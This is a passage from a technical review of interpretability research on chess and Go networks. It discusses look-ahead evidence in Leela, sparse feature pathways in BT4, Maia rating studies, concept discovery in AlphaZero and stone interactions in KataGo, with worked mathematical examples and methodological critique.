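The evidence comes from a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with a collection of tactical puzzles and kept only 2.5% of them. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were much weaker in the remaining 17%, where removing the key L12H12 weight had less effect than removing all the others. In a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Jenner wrote that the results had been noisy and often small before the team discarded puzzles that the small network could solve. The filter is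 a reasonable way to find look-ahead if it exists, and the team did not adjust its thresholds to improve the results. But averages over these puzzles can't be used to estimate how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

A reader of that post, p.b., proposed that the network recognises multi-move patterns instead of looking ahead. In the worked puzzle, it might have learned that knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Such a pattern must include the rook's access to h4, and the network could well store that information on h4. Patching would then show that this future square is important, and a probe could read the rook move, even if the network had not worked through the moves one at a time.

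None of the experiments rules out sophisticated pattern matching, and Cruz concedes that the results cannot distinguish it from true planning. The network reuses one head at several depths and piece-movement heads across the board, which makes a large collection of unrelated patterns less plausible. The dependence on sacrifices and checkmates makes such a collection more plausible. A better test would use positions that need a familiar kind of calculation in an unfamiliar setting, ideally with control over the training data. A general procedure should work better on these positions than stored patterns would.

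Patching experiments also need careful controls. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examined the Stockfish-trained network from the Chess960 study. A linear probe detected pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king, and patching along the probe's direction changed the network's value predictions. But patching along a nearly unrelated direction, for a king in line with an enemy piece, had a larger effect at the same strength, and the recommended move rarely changed. The look-ahead experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure the probability of the correct move and compare the future square with all the others. They still give stronger evidence of where important information is located than of what it represents, which is why Lin and colleagues break the activations into sparse features to trace a whole move.

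Whether this counts as search depends on what the network does with a line after representing it. Jenner points out in the post that a network could look ahead without searching, by considering one promising line and, if it fails, falling back on a safe move without examining another. Cruz's two-line puzzles suggest that the network sometimes does more, but no experiment has shown it expanding a tree or revising its estimate of a move as it examines further replies. A single pass through 15 layers leaves little room for such revision.

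## Can the computation behind one chess move be traced?

Activation patching can locate the squares that matter for a move, but it replaces all the activations at a square together. Researchers have to divide those activations into smaller parts to find out what they represent and how one layer's result leads to the next.

### From neurons to features

The smallest ready-made parts are neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes in the middle of its feed-forward step. They are hard to interpret, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives two reasons for this in language models. A neuron is seldom zero, so it plays some part in almost every input. It is also often polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. A chess neuron might respond to both a pinned knight and an open file. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which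 the network represents more properties than it has neurons, so each property is a direction across many neurons and the directions overlap.

Sparse decomposition tries to recover those directions. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that works in two steps:

$$\mathbf{z}=\text{Top-}K(W_E\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_E),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}=W_D\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_D$$

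The encoder $W_E$ turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a score for every feature. Top-$K$ keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder $W_D$ holds one direction per feature, and the output $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's remaining score, plus a constant $\mathbf{b}_D$. If $K=2$ and four features score 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 1.5 times the second direction plus 0.9 times the third, plus $\mathbf{b}_D$. Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ as close as possible to a target, which for a sparse autoencoder is $\mathbf{x}$ itself. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes this as a search for the dictionary of directions that allows the sparsest representation of the data.

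A sparse autoencoder shows what the activations contain but not how the network computed them. A transcoder uses the same two equations, but it takes the input of a feed-forward step and predicts that step's output, so its features describe part of the network's computation.

Attention needs another tool because it moves information between squares. In language models, He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that attention heads have the same problem as neurons, since one head can do several jobs and several heads can share one. Their low-rank sparse attention imitates an attention step with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head $h$ writes along a single direction, and its activation at square $i$ is

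$$z_i^h=\sum_j A_{ij}^h\,(\mathbf{w}_V^h\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}^h$ sets how much square $j$ contributes to square $i$, and $\mathbf{w}_V^h$ maps the activations at $j$ to a single number. Because the formula is a sum over squares, an analyst can trace an activation to its source, for instance a signal on h7 to a bishop on d3.

### Features in a Leela network

BT4 is a Leela network with 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. Without search, it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. Lin and colleagues fitted a transcoder and a sparse attention module to every layer. Each module has 16,384 features, of which 30 can be active on a square. The researchers trained the modules on activations from 800 million squares, equivalent to 12.5 million positions, and used another 100 million squares for analysis. All the squares came from games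 between people on Lichess, but BT4 learned from self-play, so ideas that arise only in its own games may be missing from the learned features.

Three chess players, with ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, judged on a scale from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The comparison was blind, so the players did not see which squares an attention feature drew on, and this probably lowered the scores for attention features. The players also rated complexity. Transcoder features averaged only 2.25 and attention features 2.54, so evidently much of what the players could recognise was simple.

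For some features, Lin and colleagues also wrote a rule that a program could check. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares on which the feature is active.

| What the feature appears to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
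| The square where the preferred move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A square that the opponent's rook covers along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A square on which the opponent's queen threatens to give mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The square that the preferred move leaves | 88.0% | 1.7% |

When the last feature is active, its rule nearly always holds (high precision), but the feature is almost never active when the rule holds (low recall). This happens when the rule is broader than the feature. If a feature responded only to rooks about to give check, every activation would fall on a square that a piece is about to leave, but most such squares would not activate it. High precision therefore shows that a label is not too narrow, but the label could still be too broad. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, in which the dictionary divides one human concept among many narrower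 features. They also ignore activations below 10% of a feature's maximum, which lowers recall further. The table in the paper covers 21 features, all chosen because they were interpretable, out of about 490,000.

### Building a pathway for one move

A reasoning pathway, as Lin and colleagues call it, is a diagram of the features that influenced a move and of their influence on one another. A single pass through BT4 produces 57,600 feature activations (30 on each of 64 squares, in 30 modules). To narrow them down, the researchers use feature steering, a causal intervention on one feature at a time:

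$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,a\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the running total of activations that each layer adds to, $a$ is the feature's activation, and $\mathbf{w}$ is its decoder direction. Setting $\alpha=-1$ subtracts the feature's contribution, and positive values amplify it. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on the position and record the active features.
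2. Remove each feature in turn and measure the change in the move's probability.
3. Keep the features with the largest effects, 200 in the main case study.
4. Remove each of these again and measure the relative change in every later feature that step 3 kept.
5. Draw an arrow wherever that change exceeds 10% of the later feature's activation.

People then label the features and group related ones. The interventions run in the original network rather than in a copy built from the sparse modules, so the measured effects on the move are real even where the modules are inaccurate. The choice of $\alpha$ matters little, because the move's probability changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 for features sampled from 100 random positions, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96.

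However, if two features carry the same information, removing only one of them may change little, and step 3 may then discard both.

### A mate in one that the network ranks second

In the main case study, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. A third capture, queen takes d7, gets 26.1%.

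The pathway for the mate includes the facts that make it work, such as the support White's bishop on d3 gives the queen on h7. Three attention features in different layers carry this information from d3 to h7. Cutting the connection in all three lowered the probability of mate only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice their contribution lowered it to 0.7%, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that several layers help carry the information. But subtracting a contribution twice removes it and then adds the opposite signal, so the drop to 0.7% does not measure how much the network normally depends on these features.

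A black knight on g7 stops Black's rook on f7 from protecting the pawn on h7. A feature for the rook's coverage is active on g7 and inactive on h7. The feature's recall is 23.8%, so its absence from h7 is weak evidence that the network represents the square as unprotected. Lin and colleagues got more convincing evidence by copying the activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook did protect the pawn. The probability of mate fell to 9.3%, and later features for a queen attack on h7 weakened or disappeared. They had predicted the direction of the change from the feature's meaning, which is a stronger test than finding that removing a feature impairs the network.

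The paper proposes that the network hesitates because White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, makes White's queen on h3 look protected and White's king look safe. This would bias the network towards a cautious continuation. The paper tests this explanation by removing the pawn from the board and, separately, by removing the feature that detects it.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature removed |
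|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The two interventions agree closely, but they are hardly independent. The feature marks the player's own pawns with 100% precision and recall, so removing it on g2 amounts to deleting the pawn from the network's representation of the board. The result shows that the pawn matters but doesn't show why.

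Explaining the move requires tracing the intermediate steps, where the measured effects are small. When Lin and colleagues removed the pawn feature, a later feature for queen exchanges weakened by 37%. But suppressing that later feature directly raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 points for the pawn feature. Removing the pawn feature also shifted the activation of a feature for rook or queen threats from g2 to g7. Copying that activation to g7 on the original board lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%. Both changes in probability are in the predicted direction, but most of the pawn feature's influence remains unexplained.

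The network computes the probabilities from raw scores. Removing the pawn feature raised the raw score for mate by 1.5 and lowered the scores of its two rivals by 3.1 and 4.2. These changes suggest that the mate became the clear favourite mainly because the alternatives' scores fell, rather than because the network had previously failed to detect the mate.

The method also adds detail to the findings on look-ahead. Lin and colleagues traced a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 as in the earlier patching experiment, which had shown only that h4 mattered. They found rook-attack features active on h4 and last-layer attention features that carry this information to g6. These features indicate what the network stores on h4, although a memorised pattern could contain the same information.

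### Are candidate moves processed in parallel?

To see whether the network works on its two most probable moves separately, Lin and colleagues compared their pathways on three measures.

Path overlap is the number of features common to both pathways divided by the number in either, with 100 features per pathway:

$$O(V_1,V_2)=\frac{|V_1\cap V_2|}{|V_1\cup V_2|}$$

Path cohesion is the average effect that removing a feature has on later features in the same pathway. Path coupling is the same average when the two features are in different pathways. If the network processes moves in parallel, overlap and coupling should be low and cohesion high.

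The average overlap was 7.05%, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of 100. Randomly sampled features would overlap by 0.17%. Overlap rose to 13.7% when both moves began on the same square, and fell to 1.63% in confident positions, where the probabilities of the two moves differed by at least 80 percentage points. In those positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling 1.8%.

These figures support parallel processing, with two qualifications. First, BT4 scores a move only from its start and landing squares, so the pathways of moves between different squares have to separate by the end. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this link with the architecture, and they found that the share of the features' total effect on those two squares approached 100% in the last layer, as the design requires. Second, the separation is clearest in the confident positions, where the comparisons are least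 reliable. The second move there has a probability of at most 10%, and Lin and colleagues mainly analyse moves above 25% because smaller probabilities are more vulnerable to noise.

Parallel processing would also fit the results of Cruz's two-line puzzles, which do not require a separate step that compares the lines.

### Networks that imitate people

Other research from 2026 applies similar methods to the Maia networks, which predict the moves that people with a given rating make. The networks learn from human games instead of self-play, so finding human concepts in them is less surprising than in Leela.

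In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the fourth and fifth of the eight layers of an early version of Maia-3. Its features can contribute to the output of later layers as well as their own, which may help when a computation is spread across several layers, as with the bishop on d3. The researchers annotated the first 20 features of each layer, in an arbitrary order. Of the 38 descriptions they print, 31 have a chess meaning, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. Six features were not interpretable and one was only partly interpretable. This is a fairer sample than Lin and colleagues' table, but the labels are less well tested. The researchers based them on the positions that activate each feature most and did not check them with rules or interventions. Some labels are awkward combinations, such as "either a rook in the corner or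 a center pawn movement option". Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary.

Maia-3 takes a rating as an input, so researchers can change its playing strength without changing its weights. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, published in September 2026, David Litman used this to ask where the computation behind a move takes place. Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and calculated an average depth:

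$$\text{centre of mass}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell}m_\ell}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the total change in the move's raw score from removing the heads of layer $\ell$ one at a time. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen together, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest ratings. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. For all four pieces, the centre moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating.

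A head in the third layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two deeper heads grew four to eight times more important for knight forks as the rating rose. One of these attends along the squares a knight can reach. Greater confidence in strong moves cannot explain the shift, because the computation for blunders also moved deeper while their probability fell. The computation for longer mating sequences did not move further than for short ones. Litman used no transcoder, so the study locates the computation without identifying its content. Its results suggest that a pathway traced under one condition may not hold under another, even in the same network.

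*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a complementary result for the older Maia-2, using positions where the network blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating, so the network still had the information when it played like a beginner. Amplifying sparse-autoencoder features related to the concept in each position raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. Information that a probe can read may therefore have little influence on a move until an intervention strengthens it.

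### What the trace leaves out

Lin and colleagues' modules reproduce only part of what they replace. They explain more than 60% of the variance in every layer, so up to 40% of the variation in a layer's output could be missing from the features. Attention in the middle layers is reproduced least accurately. Steering runs in the original network, so the missing part still affects the move, but it does not appear in any pathway. A different sparse method may not recover it either, because Zhengfu He and colleagues found that the errors of sparse attention and of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer tend to coincide. Even a good reconstruction does not prove that the features are real. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that nobody can verify whether a feature is genuine or a by-product of the reconstruction without knowing the network's true components.

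Lin and colleagues also present pathways for only five positions, and only the one with the mate on h7 received the full set of targeted interventions. In the hardest example, BT4 finds a knight sacrifice that the team's strongest annotator might have missed. Labels in the pathway describe an open file for a rook, a future queen check and a likely reply by Black, but the explanation of this move rests on those labels alone. Producing many more pathways would take a lot of expert time, because language models still label the features unreliably.

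Finally, the pathways trace the policy for a single position, but Leela normally searches before it moves. In the main case study, even a short search would try the queen capture on h7 and find that it is checkmate under the rules. Leela would then play it, even though the policy does not strongly favor it, for reasons the pathway explains. When search overturns the network's first choice in a less clear position, it does so because of the values of positions further down the tree. Each of those values comes from a separate pass through the network, and Lin and colleagues' method would have to trace the value output as well as the policy to explain them.

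## How can strategies without a human name be extracted?

Linear probes and sparse features both depend on people to label or recognise a concept, so they work least well for strategies that players have never named. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* also decomposes AlphaZero's activations without using labels, and people could interpret several of the resulting factors. A new strategy would more likely be among the factors they could not interpret.

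In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used tests that need no label instead of relying on people to recognize concepts. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in a layer's activations. It must help another player choose moves to count as knowledge, and contain as little unrelated information as possible to count as a unit. They searched for dynamic concepts, which apply to a sequence of positions and give a reason for a plan, such as moving the pieces from one side of the board to the other. Static concepts, such as having both bishops, apply to a single position.

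### From lines of play to a vector

The method starts from AlphaZero's search tree and has four steps.

1. Take the line that the search chose, to a depth of $T$ moves.
2. Take lines from the same tree that the search rejected because of a lower value or fewer visits. Some branch off at the starting position and others a few moves later.
3. Run every position in these lines through the network and record the activations of one layer.
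4. Find the sparsest vector that scores the chosen line higher than each rejected line at every step.

Step 2 leaves out rejected lines whose values and visit counts are close to those of the chosen line, because AlphaZero may have had no particular reason to prefer one over the other. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), sets thresholds for this. Step 4 solves

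$$\min_{\mathbf v}\;\lVert\mathbf v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf z_t^{+}\;\ge\;\mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf z_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\; j\le\tilde T$$

Here $\mathbf z_t^{+}$ holds the activations at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $\mathbf z_{t,j}^{-}$ holds those at step $t$ of a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. The last branching point, $\tilde T$, is normally $T-5$, so that every rejected line continues for several moves. The norm $\lVert\mathbf v\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values, which is also used to keep probes sparse. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

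Taken literally, the equations that define the method allow the zero vector as a useless solution. It gives every position a score of 0, which satisfies "at least as high", and it has the smallest possible norm. A common remedy is to require the chosen line to score higher by some margin. If the margin is the same everywhere, its size changes the vector's length but not its direction.

Suppose that a layer has three activations. At one step, the chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (1, 0, −1), and at the next step they are (1, 1, 0). With a margin of 1, the vector has to satisfy

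$$v_1-v_3\ge 1,\qquad v_1+v_2\ge 1$$

The vector (0, 1, −1) meets both conditions and has a norm of 2, but the solution is (1, 0, 0), which has a norm of 1. The first activation is enough on its own because it is higher in the chosen line at both steps. Minimising the sum of squares instead would give (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), which spreads the concept over all three activations.

Schut and colleagues distinguish active planning, where the player chooses a line because it increases something they want, such as piece activity, from prophylactic planning, where the line avoids something, such as losing a piece. For prophylactic planning, they reverse the inequality. If the margin is reversed too, the toy case gives (−1, 0, 0), the same direction with the opposite sign. The optimisation therefore can't determine whether AlphaZero is seeking one thing or avoiding its opposite.

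Some vector will nearly always fit, even if it applies to no other position, because there are far more unknowns than conditions. A line ten moves deep with five branching points gives at most 50 inequalities, whereas layer 19 of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations. The vector might also just track the network's own value estimate, since the search tends to choose lines with higher values.

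Schut and colleagues validated their optimisation method for finding concept vectors on concepts that already had human labels. In the preprint, they checked whether the vectors for these concepts still satisfied their constraints on held-out positions. They also shifted a layer's activations along each vector to test whether amplifying the concept influenced the network's play. These checks support an unnamed concept only indirectly, because they test the method and not the new concept's vector. A direct test would be to subtract that vector from the activations and check whether AlphaZero abandons the corresponding plan.

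### Can another network learn the concept?

The first filter, teachability, removes vectors that do not help a weaker player. It relies on prototypes, which are other positions where, at every step, the vector scores the line chosen by search at least as high as a rejected line. A vector that fits only the position it came from will have few prototypes.

The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that already plays chess but has not yet learned the concept. Schut and colleagues measure how well a checkpoint has learned it by policy overlap, the share of prototypes for which student and teacher give the highest probability to the same move. They choose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2.

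Training then adjusts the student to minimise

$$\sum_{x\in X_{\text{train}}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x),\pi_s(x)\big)$$

where $\pi_t$ and $\pi_s$ are the policies of teacher and student, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. If the teacher gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.53. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. A random part of the prototypes stays out of the training, and the rise in overlap on those positions measures what the student has learned.

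Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because almost any lesson from a stronger player might help. These students improved much less than those trained on prototypes. In the paper's plotted examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach.

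The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule that the student must start with an overlap below 0.2. The figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of concepts that students tried and failed to learn.

The comparison with random positions does not show how much of the gain is specific to the concept. Students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, so the prototypes may be good teaching material in general, perhaps because their chosen and rejected lines differ clearly. Training a student on one concept's prototypes and testing it on another's would measure the concept-specific gain, but the paper's four comparisons do not include this test. The student is also an earlier version of its teacher, with the same architecture, so its success does not guarantee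 that a person could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues tested that separately with four grandmasters.

### Is the concept absent from human games?

To find concepts that people might not know, Schut and colleagues concentrated on what AlphaZero learned late in training. They took two versions that differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one should score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker, and selected positions where the two policies preferred different moves. These disagreements may reflect new knowledge, but also may reflect a shift between moves of similar quality, as with AlphaZero's varying opening preferences.

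They then compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They ran positions from both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, stacked the activations into one matrix per set, with one row per position, and computed each matrix's rank. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce all the rows. The comparison used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer.

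| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of the main network) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more independent directions than human games, a difference of about 5%, so at least 412 directions lie outside the span of the human sample. Schut and colleagues treat the number of independent directions, or rank, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23, where the gap was widest.

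The second filter, novelty, applies the comparison to each concept separately. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, provides a list of perpendicular directions for each set of games. The list normally starts with the directions that contribute most to the activations. The novelty score measures how much better the first $k$ directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept's vector than the first $k$ from human games:

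$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

The vectors $\mathbf u_i^{h}$ come from the human games and $\mathbf u_i^{a}$ from AlphaZero's. The paper writes them as columns of the matrix whose columns have one entry per position. They must come from the matrix with one entry per activation in each column, because the concept vector has that length.

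For example, a concept in a layer with two activations might be the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the leading direction might be (1, 0) in the human games and (0, 1) in AlphaZero's. With $k=1$, the human direction reproduces only the 0.6, which leaves an error of $0.8^2=0.64$. AlphaZero's direction reproduces only the 0.8, which leaves an error of $0.6^2=0.36$. The novelty score is the difference, $0.64-0.36=0.28$, which is positive because AlphaZero's direction reconstructs the concept better. With $k=2$, both sets of directions reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the score is zero.

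Schut and colleagues accepted a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every value of $k$ they tried. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability stage. The two filters together would leave about 175 of 10,000 initial candidates.

### From "outside human games" to "unknown to humans"

A concept can score as novel even if it lies within the span of human games. In the toy case, a test that stopped at $k=1$ would accept the concept, even though the human games span the whole plane. The score shows that a direction is more prominent in AlphaZero's games, possibly because AlphaZero uses a familiar idea more often.

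The higher rank of AlphaZero's games could also come from familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations. Schut and colleagues point out that the ranks of the inputs are almost equal, so a greater variety of positions should not explain the gap. But input rank does not measure how pieces combine. Suppose one set of games has positions with a knight on a certain square or a bishop on another, but never both, while a second set also has positions with both. The inputs from each set span two directions. In a layer that responds specifically to the pair, only the second set produces a third direction, although any player could understand a position with both pieces.

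Even a sample with more positions than activations can miss rare patterns. Computing the rank for several separate samples of grandmaster games would show whether a gap of 412 is unusual, but the table gives only one figure for each layer and set of games.

A direction that no human game contains may still correspond to something people know, because games record only what players chose and what their opponents allowed. Masters study the checkmate with bishop and knight although it rarely occurs, and they analyse many lines that they then decide not to play. Conversely, a concept inside the span of human games may be new to the people who played them, since players can reach a position without understanding why it is good.

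Schut and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they note that a discovered concept may be closely related to known general ideas, such as a sacrifice or a long-term weakness, and still be new in how it applies to certain arrangements of pieces. The filter lets them rank candidates repeatably without relying on anyone's judgement of novelty. However, measurements of a network's activations can only suggest which concepts might be new to experts, and confirming that they are new requires evidence about the experts themselves.

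### What the extracted concepts look like

The method produces a vector and a set of prototypes, but no description of the concept. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would do so by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, this slow plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

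Two prototypes of another concept show why a concept can be hard to name. In the first, White moves a bishop to g5, provokes Black's pawn to h6 and then retreats the bishop to e3, where it could have gone at once. The pawn move weakens Black's king, and in the line that AlphaZero calculates, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After that sacrifice, White is better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it is not. In the second prototype, White plays a quiet queen move to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open the position.

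Both plans improve White's pieces and prepare an unusual sacrifice, but this description would fit many positions. Schut and colleagues concede that what the examples have in common may not be immediately clear. The same vector selected both plans, so they share a direction in AlphaZero's activations. However, they may not share a single idea, because one direction may respond to several unrelated things. Contrasting the chosen line with several rejected lines makes such a mixture less likely but does not rule it out.

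Schut and colleagues built a graph that links the second concept's vector to the vectors of human concepts, with weights that reflect how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur together. They found positive links with space and with recapturing material, and suggest that the plans aim to gain space and that a recapture may follow later in the line. The graph relates the concept to familiar ones, but many different strategies could have the same links.

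### Learning a dictionary from contrasted lines

Schut and colleagues look for one concept per plan, although they acknowledge a plan may combine several. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) uses the same contrast between chosen and rejected lines to train a sparse autoencoder on a Leela network. The autoencoder learns one dictionary of features from many pairs of lines, so several features can describe the same plan.

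Each training example joins the activations for the starting position to those for a later position. One member of a pair takes the later position from the chosen line and the other takes it from a rejected line. Poupart divides the features into shared features $c$, which should describe the common starting position, and differentiating features $d$, which should describe what distinguishes the lines. Besides the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, the loss includes

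$$\lVert c^{+}-c^{-}\rVert_1+\lVert d^{+}\odot d^{-}\rVert_1$$

where the plus sign marks the chosen line, the minus sign marks the rejected line, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Suppose the shared features are (1, 0.5) for the chosen line and (1, 0.2) for the rejected one. The first term is then 0.3, and training reduces it by making the two sets agree. If the differentiating features are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), their product is (0, 0, 1). Only the third feature incurs a penalty, because it is active in both lines.

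Poupart then fitted a linear probe to predict from the features whether an example came from a chosen or a rejected line. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 for the differentiating features and 0.537 for the shared ones. These values come from the paper's table, but its text reverses the comparison. Random guessing on balanced data would score about 0.5. The differentiating features therefore contain little information that a linear probe can use to separate the two kinds of line, although the training loss included a term for this purpose.

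Poupart presents hand-picked features that resemble familiar concepts. One seems to respond to the safety of pieces and another to threats by a rook. Poupart also grouped the features automatically by the positions that activate them, which could help people explore a large dictionary, but they would still have to interpret the features themselves. Some features mean different things for White and Black because the network's input flips the board. Unlike Schut and colleagues, Poupart did not test whether another player could learn from a feature or whether it was absent from human games. The study shows how to extract candidates in an open program, but the evidence that any of them is an unfamiliar strategy is weak.

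### Splitting a Go position into groups of stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for unfamiliar patterns on the board itself instead of in the activations. They removed stones from a position, recorded KataGo's value each time, and worked out which groups of stones affect the value together. They express the value $v$ as the log odds of a win for White. The joint effect of a set of stones $S$ is

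$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

where $x_T$ is the board with only the stones in $T$ left from the set under study, and $|S|$ is the number of stones in $S$. Suppose that the value is 0 without two white stones, 0.2 with only the first, 0.1 with only the second and 1.0 with both. Their joint effect is $1.0-0.2-0.1+0=0.7$, the part of White's advantage that requires both stones.

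This formula describes AND relationships, in which the effect disappears if any stone is missing. Zhou and colleagues added OR relationships, in which any one of the stones is enough to produce the effect. If either of two stones raises the value by 0.5 and the second adds nothing, an AND description needs three terms (0.5 for each stone and −0.5 for the pair), while an OR description needs only one term of 0.5.

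The number of boards doubles with every stone, so Zhou and colleagues studied ten stones at a time, five of each colour, and treated the rest as a fixed background, which gave 1,024 boards per position. They typically needed 100 to 250 interactions to explain one value. To simplify the explanation, they looked for coalitions, groups of stones that appear in many interactions, and credited each coalition with a share of every interaction that contains it. For example, a coalition of three stones receives three quarters of the effect of an interaction among four.

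The accuracy of such an explanation is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula has one term for every possible set of stones, so algebra guarantees that it reproduces all 1,024 values, whatever the network does. More than 90% of the interactions had small effects, which algebra does not guarantee, but this result is partly due to the fitting procedure, which looks for the fewest and simplest interactions. The procedure can divide each value freely between AND and OR terms and adjust it by up to 0.38 as presumed noise, enough to change a winning probability from 50% to 59%.

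Removing stones also creates boards that hardly ever occur in a game, such as one missing five white stones but no black ones. KataGo's values level off on these lopsided boards, probably because its training positions have similar numbers of stones of each colour. Zhou and colleagues corrected for the average shift in value at each level of imbalance, but the value of an individual board may still be unreliable.

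People chose which patterns to examine. Zhou and colleagues annotated 50 coalitions by hand with guidance from professional players, who were also co-authors. Several results matched the players' understanding. For instance, adding one white stone to a coalition lowered its value for White, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other results confused them. One coalition of three stones favoured White by 1.00, but swapping one stone for another made it favour Black by 1.15.

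A result like this may point to a shape that players have overlooked. It may also come from KataGo's unreliable values on boards with missing stones, or from an error in its evaluation of the original position. The method covers only the value of a single position, without search, so players would have to work out for themselves a line of play that shows how either side benefits from the shape before they could learn anything from it.

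## Can experts learn the extracted strategies?

A concept that helps an earlier version of AlphaZero may not help a person. So Schut and colleagues tried to teach the concepts they had extracted to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

### The grandmaster study

The study had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster looked for the best move in a set of puzzles. The puzzles were prototypes of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept.
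2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's move and the continuation from its search.
3. The grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

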